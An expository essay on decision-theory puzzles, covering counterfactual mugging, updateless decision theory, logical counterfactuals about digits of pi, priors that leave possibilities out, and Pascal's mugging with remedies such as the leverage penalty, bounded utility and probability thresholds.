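The same commenter addressed whether meeting Omega entitles you to forget about No-mega by comparing the case to a room with a red and a green button. You were 75% confident that a sign would offer $5 for pressing the red button, but it offers $5 for pressing the green one. An updateless agent doesn't update on the sign, but it still presses the green button, as if it had updated, because its choice on seeing this sign has no effect in the cases where it would have seen the other.

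The comparison explains how an updateless agent can respond sensibly to a sign, but it doesn't solve the problem of No-mega. No-mega pays you according to what you would do on meeting Omega, so your choice in front of Omega affects what you get if No-mega exists. You can still give No-mega a lower prior because it is complicated, but discounting it because Omega appeared instead would be updating.

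Nesov's own defence was more modest. The usual calculation is made from the position of someone who knows about Omega's deal but not how the coin landed, and in his problem nobody is ever in that position. He admitted that there is no deep reason to forget the coin's result and remember Omega. Updateless choice is meant to set aside everything, but setting aside only the result leaves a problem that people can solve. That is reasonable when constructing a puzzle, but it is much less help to someone who meets Omega unexpectedly and wants to know which facts to ignore.

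### Possibilities that never go away

*In defense of open minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that this makes updateless agents bad at learning. Its example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants admire updating and richly reward anyone who updates everywhere else. Suppose your prior gives you a one-half chance of ending up there instead of on Earth, and you then find that you are on Earth. An agent who updates can forget about the lizards, but if the reward is large enough, an updateless agent has to keep refusing Omega for the sake of a reward in a world it knows it isn't in.

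One reader objected that there might be as many lizards with the opposite tastes. Demski granted that he had overstated the problem, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel out. He thinks remote possibilities will often influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own branch does. Starting with a narrow prior would avoid this, but then the agent couldn't learn much about an unfamiliar world.

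In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100, citing the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, you would have received $10,000 in every week for which Omega predicted that you would pay on tails. Judged from before the toss, each payment looks as good as the first. By the hundredth week you have paid $10,000, and Demski suspects that many people who would happily have paid once will begin to feel foolish. One reader did not share this intuition and saw no real difference between this case and a single mugging in which Omega asks for payment by instalments.

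Demski suggests thinking of the branches as bargaining with each other. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask you for money five times. A standard rule for fair bargains chooses the outcome that maximizes the product of what the two sides end up with, so neither can be ruined for the other's benefit.

| Times you pay | Tails branch | Heads branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 million |
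| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Under this rule you pay twice and then stop, whereas someone who maximises the average pays all five times. The rule is hard to apply to Nesov's original problem. As Demski says, someone in the tails branch only loses by paying, so they have no reason to accept the bargain unless they gain something elsewhere.

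Demski also considers letting the prior change over time. The agent would reason from a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually takes every observation into account. Such an agent might pay Omega for the first few months and then stop. But it could foresee this from the start, and by its original prior, continuing to pay would be better, so it has a reason to bind itself to do so. One commenter thought this dilemma had no general solution, because you can't tell in advance which news will be safe to take into account. Demski answered that an agent who faces the same offer many times can at least accept some of the offers and refuse others.

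### A digit of pi

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because the digit is even. An odd digit would have counted as heads. If you had no idea beforehand what the digit was, your credence that it was odd was one half, so the value of paying is $4,950, as before.

But it is unclear what it would mean for the digit to have been odd. A coin can land either way, or at least we can describe a slightly different throw in which it does, whereas no event could have changed the digits of pi. Anybody who pays Omega for the sake of the other branch is now doing so for a mathematical impossibility.

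You can't work out how a covered coin landed by thinking about it, but if the coin is replaced with a digit of pi, you can calculate the digit and go from a credence of one half to certainty without observing anything new in the world. So a person who chooses the plan that looked best before they saw the evidence must also decide whether to use the credences they had before they did the calculation.

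Omega's task also gets harder. Suppose you are a computer program with the rule "work out the digit, and pay only if it is odd". The digit Omega has chosen is odd, and Omega wants to know what you would have done if it had been even. If Omega just runs you, you will work out that the digit is odd, pay, and collect the prize, even though you would never pay on an even digit. To detect this, Omega has to run a version of you in which it has overwritten the result of the calculation.

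Nesov thought Omega could do this because hardly any of your other beliefs depend on the 10,000th digit of pi. A commenter asked what would happen if the question were whether 0 is odd. Nesov answered that the operation would be much harder, because such a fact is connected to beliefs throughout a person's thinking. The commenter concluded that there is no objective fact about what you would do if 1 were even, and that the answer depends on how Omega goes about it. The answer is clear if Omega considers only what you would do if *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can find out by telling you.

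Philosophers call a supposition of something logically impossible a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, point out that some counterpossibles seem sensible. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if a certain mathematical conjecture were false, and that description would still seem right after someone proved the conjecture. But the rules of logic don't separate sensible counterpossibles from silly ones, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

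Soares and Fallenstein give an example of what can go wrong. A program always picks Low, which is worth 1, although it could have had Medium for 2 or High for 3. Someone looks for the best option by searching for proofs of the form "if the program picks this, it gets 3". Since it can be proved that the program never picks Medium, it can also be proved that if it picks Medium, it gets 3. If the search tries Medium before High, it will recommend Medium. They knew of no satisfactory method for handling such suppositions and weren't certain that one exists. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* identifies the same gap.

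### Whose ignorance should count?

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) compares two agents who face Omega's question about pi. The slower agent can't compute the digit and should pay, while the quicker one finds it as obvious as 1 = 1 and should refuse. But if the slower agent could design the quicker one, it would design that agent to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that the quicker agent should therefore inherit a "logical prior" from its creator and keep caring about mathematically impossible worlds as much as its creator did.

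Inheriting someone's ignorance could be expensive. Suppose a bookmaker offers you an even bet of $100 on whether the digit is odd or even. You should obviously work out the digit and win. The workshop's solution, which builds on an idea of Wei Dai's, is to choose a procedure instead of an answer. Say you weight "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" equally. Betting on "even" straight away is worth

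0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $100 = $0,

but the procedure "work out the digit, then bet on the result" wins $100 in both cases. With Omega, the procedure "pay without using the digit" is worth $4,950, while "work out the digit, and pay only if it is odd" is worth nothing. The same agent therefore calculates for the bookmaker and not for Omega.

The hard part is saying what would follow if the digit were odd, given that it isn't. The workshop's participants abandoned two attempts before settling on a third, in which the agent starts from several sets of axioms, including false ones such as ordinary arithmetic plus "this digit is odd". It samples valid proofs from each set and looks at how often they connect a procedure with a given payoff. A finite sample of proofs is enough for a good approximation. However, someone still has to decide how much weight each set of axioms gets, which is again the problem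 of choosing a prior.

A simpler compromise is to update on your calculations but not on your observations. One commenter prefers this because it never gives you a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and you still pay Omega when it uses a coin. You would do badly in a world full of predictors asking about pi, but the commenter doubts that many such predictors exist.

### Priors that leave things out

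A prior over everything that could possibly happen would let you avoid all these choices, but no one with limited powers of reasoning can have one. The ordinary rules of probability require certainty about every mathematical truth, so anyone who followed them perfectly would already know every digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant add a more basic reason in *Embedded Agency*. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete description of it, let alone descriptions of all the alternatives. Standard guarantees about learning assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and there is no comparable theory for an agent whose hypotheses probably leave it out.

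Researchers have made some progress on mathematical ignorance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method treats each claim as a stock whose price can change every day, while a slow process of deduction produces new theorems. The prices must be set so that no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. "The 10,000th digit of pi is odd" might trade at 50¢ on the tenth day and at almost nothing once the calculation shows it is false.

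This describes what a reasonable but limited thinker might believe along the way, but not which day's prices an updateless chooser should use. MBlume's urn had a prediction market too, and the chart of its prices was part of the problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies priors over whole universes, in which the agent is also uncertain about its own policy. One of them is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment are never independent, and no fixed bound limits how strongly they are linked. Omega's offer requires exactly this kind of link between what you would do and how the world treats you, so a prior that contains such links from the start is useful. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and a change of language could easily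 add or remove the couple of bits that were enough to decide between Omega and No-mega.

A prior can also leave out something that never occurred to you. Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent predicts her perfectly and moves first. She gets 0 if only the opponent swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. Her best plan is to keep going whatever the opponent does, because the opponent will foresee this and swerve.

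Then the opponent keeps going. Alice realizes that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. If she should have given meeting one a prior probability of p, her plan was worth −10 × p, while a plan to swerve on seeing the opponent keep going was worth −1. So she should have planned to swerve if p was above one in ten. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to the old plan and risks a crash. An open-minded one works out the prior it should have started with and follows the best plan based on that prior.

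A sane opponent who knows that Alice is open-minded can exploit this by deliberately driving on, which makes her think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback and still prefer open-mindedness, because a plan that ignores a relevant possibility isn't the best plan in the agent's own later judgment.

Their approach suits Nesov's problem in one way, since the person who meets Omega had never thought of such a deal and has to ask what prior they should have had. But once somebody tells them about No-mega, they should include it in that prior too. Someone could then change what they ought to do by describing new predictors, unless they had a principled way to decide how probable each one is. Macé and colleagues leave open how to decide this.

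Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, you keep the ratios between your credences in the old possibilities when you think of a new one. Suppose your credences were 0.3 in a red marble and 0.7 in a blue one, and then you realize the marble might be green. If you give green 0.2, red drops to 0.24 and blue to 0.56. The rule doesn't determine how much credence green should get. Critics add that a new idea can sometimes be evidence about the old possibilities, in which case the ratios should change.

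In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) goes further and allows a new idea to make you drop your prior altogether. His agent has several candidate priors, trusts some more than others, and acts on the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it revises both the priors and its confidence in them, and may end up trusting a different one most. This seems a realistic picture of how people change their minds, but it makes it even less clear what going back to "your prior" would mean.

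## One-off gambles and Pascal's mugger

Nesov stipulated that Omega is honest and that you know it. Otherwise, you would also have to decide how likely Omega is to be telling the truth, and whether even a tiny probability is reason enough to pay when the promised reward is large enough. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) raises this second problem without a coin toss. A stranger says that unless you give him five dollars, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill more people than anyone could count. You don't believe him, but you can't quite rule it out.

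### The mugger's arithmetic

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer and supplied numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. Pascal puts the chance that such a man would keep a promise at about one in 1,000, so the mugger promises to return the next day with 2,000 times the money. Pascal declines because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension. He asks how likely it is that he has magical powers and would use them to keep any promise he made that night, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

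The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which Bostrom calls 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be a fair swap. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, so paying is worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils.

Pascal can find no flaw in this and hands over his wallet.

Pascal's calculation depends on his values as well as his credence. He counts 2,000 happy days as twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit, and he doesn't mind risk. He also named his credence before he heard the promise. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal saw that a bigger promise was less likely to come true, and he could have said the same about the happy days.

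Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, thinks Bostrom's prize is too small to cause much trouble. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸, which is low enough to make the deal a bad one. His own example used the number 3^^^^3. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each three being the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

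Numbers like 3^^^^3 are awkward for formal priors that halve a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description. The number can be described in half a line, so including it makes the mugger's story only slightly more complicated, and the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was worried about an artificial intelligence built to calculate in this way. A person would dismiss the mugger, but the program would take whichever action had the highest expected utility.

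The problem can also arise without a mugger. Suppose you give probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to a series of ever stranger hypotheses, on which your act would do 3, 9, 27 and so on units of good. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. These products keep growing, so their sum is not a finite expected utility. According to LessWrong's summary of the problem, Peter de Blanc proved more generally that if an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and its utilities are unbounded, the expected utility of whatever it does is undefined.

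### What the encounter makes certain

Once the mugger has spoken, your credence that somebody is making you this offer is 1, even if that morning you would have put it at one in a million. But your credence that he can deliver goes up only to the extent that people with magical powers are likelier than others to say such things. Suppose your credence that a given stranger has the powers was 10⁻¹⁷ before he spoke, and that someone with the powers would be ten times as likely as anyone else to make the offer. Your credence is now about 10⁻¹⁶, which is Pascal's figure.

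Meeting a man in an alley who makes absurd claims is improbable only in the way that any particular encounter is, and there are plenty of ordinary explanations for it. People can mistakenly reason that one wildly improbable thing has just happened, so a second is no longer so hard to believe.

When Omega said "tails", your credence that you would get the $10,000 fell to 0, whereas the mugger's offer leaves the happy days possible and perhaps a little more likely. So someone who refuses Omega because they always act on their present credences can't refuse Pascal's mugger for the same reason.

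Calculating from the prior also leads to the conclusion that Pascal should pay. Nobody in Bostrom's story predicts what Pascal will do, so the probability of the encounter cancels, as it did in the raffle.

One possible reply is that the mugger's offer gives you no more reason to pay than to refuse. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, compare the offer to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. An old objection to the Wager is that many gods are possible, and some might reward unbelief. Likewise, there might be many muggers, including one you haven't thought of who will reward you just as richly for keeping your wallet. Hiller and Hasan think you may discount the mugger's offer as long as there are enough unmentioned offers like it that reward refusing.

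Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply, because the two probabilities would have to balance far too precisely. A man who says he will save people if you pay is surely at least slightly more likely to save them than to kill them. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest difference determines whether you should pay. No-mega raised the same question about Omega, but the prize there was only $10,000, so a rough estimate of the two probabilities was good enough.

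### Peirce's two packs of cards

You might instead deny that a probability of one in 10 quadrillion means anything here, because you will meet this mugger only once and he either has the powers or doesn't.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), took this thought seriously for gambles of every kind. He held that probability belongs to types of inference that people can repeat indefinitely. If you infer that a card from a certain pack will be red, the probability is the proportion of such inferences that would be true in the long run. A single inference is either true or false, so it has no probability by itself. Philosophers now call such views frequentist.

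But Peirce also saw how hard this is to accept. He imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the second has twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card will take him to eternal happiness and a black one to everlasting misery. He will never draw again, but Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the first pack.

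His solution was that logic requires people to identify their interests with those of an unlimited community. A man who cares about everyone who ever faces such a choice has a good reason to favour the first pack, because it saves twenty-five out of every twenty-six people who draw from it. This explains the choice only if he cares about them. But the first pack would still seem the right choice if he were completely selfish, or the last person alive.

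In *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), Peirce still denied that the theory of probability covers individual instances. But he thought it was a good argument to tell a woman afraid to board a steamer how rarely such voyages go wrong. It is hard to see why this should reassure her unless the figure has some bearing on her own voyage.

The subjective reply is that a probability can describe what someone knows about a single case, like your credence of one half in the covered coin. A treatise for actuaries, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, gives the example of a ball already drawn from a bag, whose colour is certain to someone who can see it but not to someone who can't. Likewise, the man with the two packs can be 96% confident of red.

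So you can assign a probability to the mugger's claim, but the subjective reply doesn't guarantee that you have good grounds for it. Unlike the man with the cards, Pascal had nothing to count when he chose one in 10 quadrillion. He could just as well have chosen one in 10 quintillion, which would have made the same offer worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 Utils.

### A die with a googolplex of sides

Someone who takes a weaker position accepts that a single case can have a probability but denies that you should multiply that probability by the prize. On this view, maximising expected utility makes sense only because it works well in the long run.

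*Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems*, a LessWrong post, tests the idea with a gambler who wants only paperclips. A casino lets the gambler give up 10 paperclips to roll a die with a googolplex of sides. (A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros.) If the gambler rolls a 1, the casino makes 3^^^^3 more paperclips. Otherwise the gambler gets nothing. The prize is so much larger than a googolplex that rolling has an enormous expected value.

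If the die has N sides, the chance of at least one win in n rolls is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

After a googolplex of rolls this comes to about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, where e is roughly 2.718. After two googolplexes it is about 1 − 1/e², or 86%, but after one roll it is almost zero. The post's author would therefore play if gamblers lived for a googolplex of years, or if a googolplex of other gamblers were also rolling dice. But if you were alone in existence and would never make another decision, the author thinks you should clearly keep your 10 paperclips.

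The argument for this strong intuition has a gap, because a run of a googolplex rolls also happens only once. If a 63% chance of winning makes that run worth starting, then a probability can guide a one-off choice, and we still need a reason why a large probability should count and a small one shouldn't. The post itself points out that any finite series of decisions can be treated as one big decision.

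Expected utility theory also has a justification that doesn't mention repetition. Its founders laid down axioms for an agent's preferences between gambles, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses *as if* maximising the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity, meaning that if you prefer C to B and B to A, you prefer C to A. Another is continuity, which Hájek and Jackson explain with a dial in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Suppose you like C best, B next and A least, and the dial sets the probability of getting C rather than A. As you turn it down from 1 to 0, you must at some point reach a gamble that you like exactly as much as B. An agent can satisfy these axioms even if it makes only one choice in its life.

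However, the axioms don't oblige you to roll the die, because they don't specify your utility function. A commenter on the casino post noted that a gambler could refuse if their utility weren't proportional to their number of paperclips. The post's author had thought that someone who just wants as many paperclips as possible couldn't have such a utility function, but then conceded the point and gave an example in which p paperclips have a utility of 1 − 1/2ᵖ. This rises with every extra paperclip but never goes above 1. A gambler who keeps 10 paperclips has a utility of 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. Rolling would almost certainly leave them with no paperclips and a utility of 0.

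You could instead give up expected utility and choose the option with the best median outcome, where the median is the outcome you are as likely to exceed as to fall short of. You would then turn down the googolplex-sided die. But another commenter worked out that someone who followed this rule and would never face another choice would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning one paperclip and a 49% chance of losing a million. And if you thought the chance of rain was 30%, you would leave your umbrella at home even if getting wet would kill you, because the median outcome is staying dry.

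The long-run defence also works better for casino bets than for the mugger's offer. Separate rolls of the die are independent, so somebody eventually wins. But Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is his credence in a single fact, that this man has magical powers. If the man has none, Pascal would never receive any of the happy days, even if he paid him every day for ever.

### The leverage penalty

Perhaps Pascal should have let his credence fall as the promise grew. In Hiller and Hasan's continuation of the story, he does this with a formula. His credence that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is

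1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

However large x is, the promise is then worth less than a millionth of a day. The mugger replies that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues are each silently promising the same. Pascal gives this a credence of 10⁻¹⁸. But if x is 100, there would be about 1.27 × 10³⁰ colleagues, and the expected gain is about 115,000 days. Pascal can switch to a formula that falls faster, but the mugger then asks what reason he has for it other than wanting to keep his wallet.

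The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason. If one person controls what happens to N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. So before you look at any evidence about who you are, your credence that you are that person should be at most about 1/N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It lowers the probability of the mugger's story in proportion to the number of lives he mentions, so naming a bigger number gains him nothing.

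The penalty isn't quite enough alone. If your credence is exactly 1/N, paying $5 saves N × 1/N = 1 life on average, which is an excellent bargain. Yudkowsky therefore adds the usual complexity penalty. If the story about magic takes 20 bits to describe, this cuts the expected benefit by a factor of about a million. The 1/N penalty may not cover Bostrom's story, where all the happy days belong to Pascal, or the casino's paperclips, because a person could not have turned out to be a paperclip.

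Now suppose the mugger produces evidence. The sky tears open, edged with blue fire, and his image appears in the gap. Bayes' rule says that you multiply the odds on a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let N be a googolplex, and suppose that you are a billion times likelier to see this if he is telling the truth. Your credence goes from 1/N to about

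10⁹ × 1/N = 10⁹/N.

A googolplex has a googol zeros, and you have cancelled nine of them. To make the claim as likely as not, you would need evidence a googolplex times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. No human could take in that much evidence, and long before that point it would be more likely that your brain had malfunctioned and made it all up.

So even when the man opens the sky, you tell him that he is lying. *Pascal's Muggle* takes its name from this reaction ("Muggle" is the word in the Harry Potter books for people without magic). The penalty has the same effect in cases without magic. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist whose simple equations fit every observation of dark energy. If the equations are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, provided that we don't destroy ourselves first. The fate of all those people would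 then depend on us, so someone who applies the penalty must reject the equations whatever astronomers observe.

This looks like dogmatism, though it breaks no rule of probability. An agent with a tiny enough prior can conditionalize perfectly and still never change its mind in practice, much like Lewis's unreasonable believer, who starts by assigning probability zero to something possible. With smaller stakes the penalty is harmless. Yudkowsky estimates that if the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, your prior for being one of the early humans on whom it depends would be about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and you get more than that by looking around the room.

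Evidence can also change what you do while hardly changing what you believe. After the sky opens, paying saves an expected N × 10⁹/N = 1 billion lives, so you hand over the five dollars while insisting that the man is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than refusing but is still uneasy, and says he would instead decide that his prior had been wrong. People who assign probabilities well shouldn't expect strong evidence for something they gave a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so if they do see it, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

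His imaginary mugger replies that if you would believe him on seeing the sky open, and there is some small chance that it will, then you already give his story a probability above 1/N. Suppose you give the sky a one in a trillion chance of opening, and would be 50% confident of his story if it did. By the ordinary rules of probability, your credence in the story must already be at least 0.5 × 10⁻¹², which is enough to justify giving him the five dollars now. Yudkowsky admits that he is being inconsistent, but says in his defence that a mind with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply. He will rethink his prior when he sees the evidence, but not because someone asks him to imagine it. This is close to the open-minded agent who works out what its prior should have been only once a new possibility comes up, and it leaves the same question about which possibilities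 deserve that treatment.

### Refusing as a policy

Many people who would refuse the mugger say, more practically, that paying one would attract others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post complained that once word got around, anybody could make a few unfounded claims with big enough numbers and control a person who pays. In the LessWrong discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, another participant wrote that a person who gives up $5 would by the same reasoning give up a house, or a lifetime of obedience.

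This argument differs from the policy argument for paying Omega because the later muggers, like Bob's future favours, would turn up in your own branch. A person who judges single acts therefore already counts them. The same participant conceded an exception. A mugger who appears out of thin air, unlike any before him, may be the only one you ever meet, in which case refusing him deters nobody. You can't deter a meteor either, and it may be sensible to spend $5 on a small chance of deflecting one.

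The argument has a bigger weakness if we take the mugger's arithmetic seriously. Each payment is worth 99 Utils to Pascal, so by his own reckoning he should welcome more muggers. He would have to worry about something like giving his wallet to this mugger when a better one was about to arrive. The harm of being exploited is also tiny compared with a threat to 3^^^^3 people. When the participant mentioned losing large amounts of money, or even letting someone launch nuclear missiles, another replied that such losses were far too small to compare.

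With stakes this large, refusing could be the better policy only if it stopped a real magician from making the threat at all. It could do that if he can predict people, like Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer. In their example, refusing is the better policy as long as the blackmailer's error rate is below one in a thousand. Here the limit is five dollars divided by the value of 3^^^^3 lives, and nobody could be confident that a magician makes mistakes that rarely. In Bostrom's version the policy argument favours paying the mugger, because a magician who makes generous offers has no reason to visit someone who is known to refuse them.

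### Capping the stakes or ignoring small chances

If neither the probabilities nor the policy gets Pascal out of trouble, he could change his values. Suppose the utility of x happy days is

1,000,000 × x ÷ (x + 1,000,000).

One day is still worth about 1 Util, but no number of days is worth more than a million Utils. The mugger's offer of 1,000 quadrillion days then has an expected value of at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000,000 = 10⁻¹⁰ Utils, so Pascal can keep his wallet without breaking any rule of expected utility theory.

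A drawback of the cap is that, on this formula, going from a billion happy days to a trillion adds 998 Utils, slightly less than going from none to a thousand. That may be reasonable for your own life, since you might run out of new things to do. It is much harder to defend if the units are other people's lives, because the formula makes saving a thousand people rather than none better than saving a trillion rather than a billion. One participant in the LessWrong discussion still leaned towards a cap after comparing its odd results with those of having no cap.

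Another remedy is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as if they were zero. Hájek and Jackson cite Nicholas J. J. Smith's proposal that in any lottery there is some threshold below which an agent need not consider an outcome. This appeals to common sense, and the threshold can vary between lotteries. But it is hard to say what counts as one outcome. If you toss a coin 54 times, every possible sequence has a probability below 10⁻¹⁶, so someone who ignored each outcome below that figure would have to ignore them all. Considering risks one at a time can also lead you to ignore risks that add up. If looking both ways prevents one accident in a million crossings, you might dismiss the benefit each time you cross, even though it saves you from a 3% risk over 30,000 crossings.

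*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 LessWrong post, seeks a principled threshold. It suggests that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. Other philosophers propose ignoring possibilities that are far-fetched rather than merely improbable. However, in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about how long humanity might last and the minute chance that an everyday act affects its future. He claims no magic.

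Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present a three-way dilemma which suggests that every remedy will have some drawback of this kind. Suppose you are certain to get one happy day, and someone repeatedly offers to multiply the number of days by a thousand if you accept a 1% cut in your probability of getting them.

| Offers accepted | Probability of getting the days | Happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
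| 1 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 96% | 10¹² |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 23,000 | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
| 3,666 | about 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10¹⁰⁹⁹⁸ |

Each offer looks very attractive, but if you accept them all, you have traded a certain happy day for Pascal's one chance in 10 quadrillion. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is a larger finite good that is better to have with that probability than the first good is to have for sure. To avoid it, you must either turn down at least one offer or prefer each option to the one before it while preferring the first to the last.

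Pascal, whose utility is capped, stops after three offers and keeps a 97% chance of a billion days instead of taking a 96% chance of a trillion. Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold accepts every offer until the next one would fall below it, then refuses a thousand times as many days because of a tiny drop in an already tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas regard refusals like these as extraordinarily timid. If you prefer each offer to the one before but still want your original day back, your preferences aren't transitive, and you might pay to make a series of trades that leaves you where you started.

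Some philosophers conclude that fanaticism is the least bad choice. Hájek and Jackson report that Wilkinson (2022) defends it because rejecting it has even stranger consequences, and that Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Russell thinks that plausible principles support both sides, so the situation is unstable. People are still looking for a better remedy. In October 2025, LessWrong carried new posts on thresholds for the mugging and on bounded utility.

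These results don't imply that anyone must pay the mugger. Someone who accepts fanaticism can still say that Pascal's estimate of one in 10 quadrillion was much too high, or that the money would be better spent on another long shot. But they can't refuse on the grounds that the probability is too small for any prize to make up for it.

### From Omega to the mugger

A verdict on Omega's mugging doesn't commit you to a verdict on Pascal's, or vice versa. Someone who keeps the $100 from Omega can point out that the prize is already lost, but nothing Pascal has learned rules out the happy days. Refusing Pascal's mugger therefore requires another reason, such as a lower credence or a cap on utility. Someone who pays Omega does so for the sake of a branch that had a prior probability of one half, and can consistently hold that a probability of one in 10 quadrillion is too small to act on.

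Some habits from the coin case remain useful. One is to ask exactly what you have learned, since "he says he can do it" and "he can do it" support very different credences. Another is to consider rival possibilities, such as No-mega in the coin case or a mugger who rewards refusal in this one, which you can't weigh without a prior. A third is to check whether your choice changes anything in other situations. In Bostrom's alley example it doesn't, so the argument about plans and acts doesn't apply.

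The two problems meet if a stranger stops you in the street, claims to be Omega, says that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. Let q be your credence, before he mentions the coin, that somebody with this story is genuine, and assume that frauds always say "tails". The plan to pay is worth

q × $4,950 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is positive when q is above about 2%. Hardly anyone would trust a stranger that much, so even a convinced updateless chooser should normally walk on. If your credence is only one in 10 quadrillion, the stranger can still make the plan look worthwhile by claiming that heads would have paid more than two quintillion dollars. Someone who updates and counts only what paying will bring about keeps the $100 however much he claims, because if he is lying there was never any prize, and if he is honest it went when the coin landed tails.
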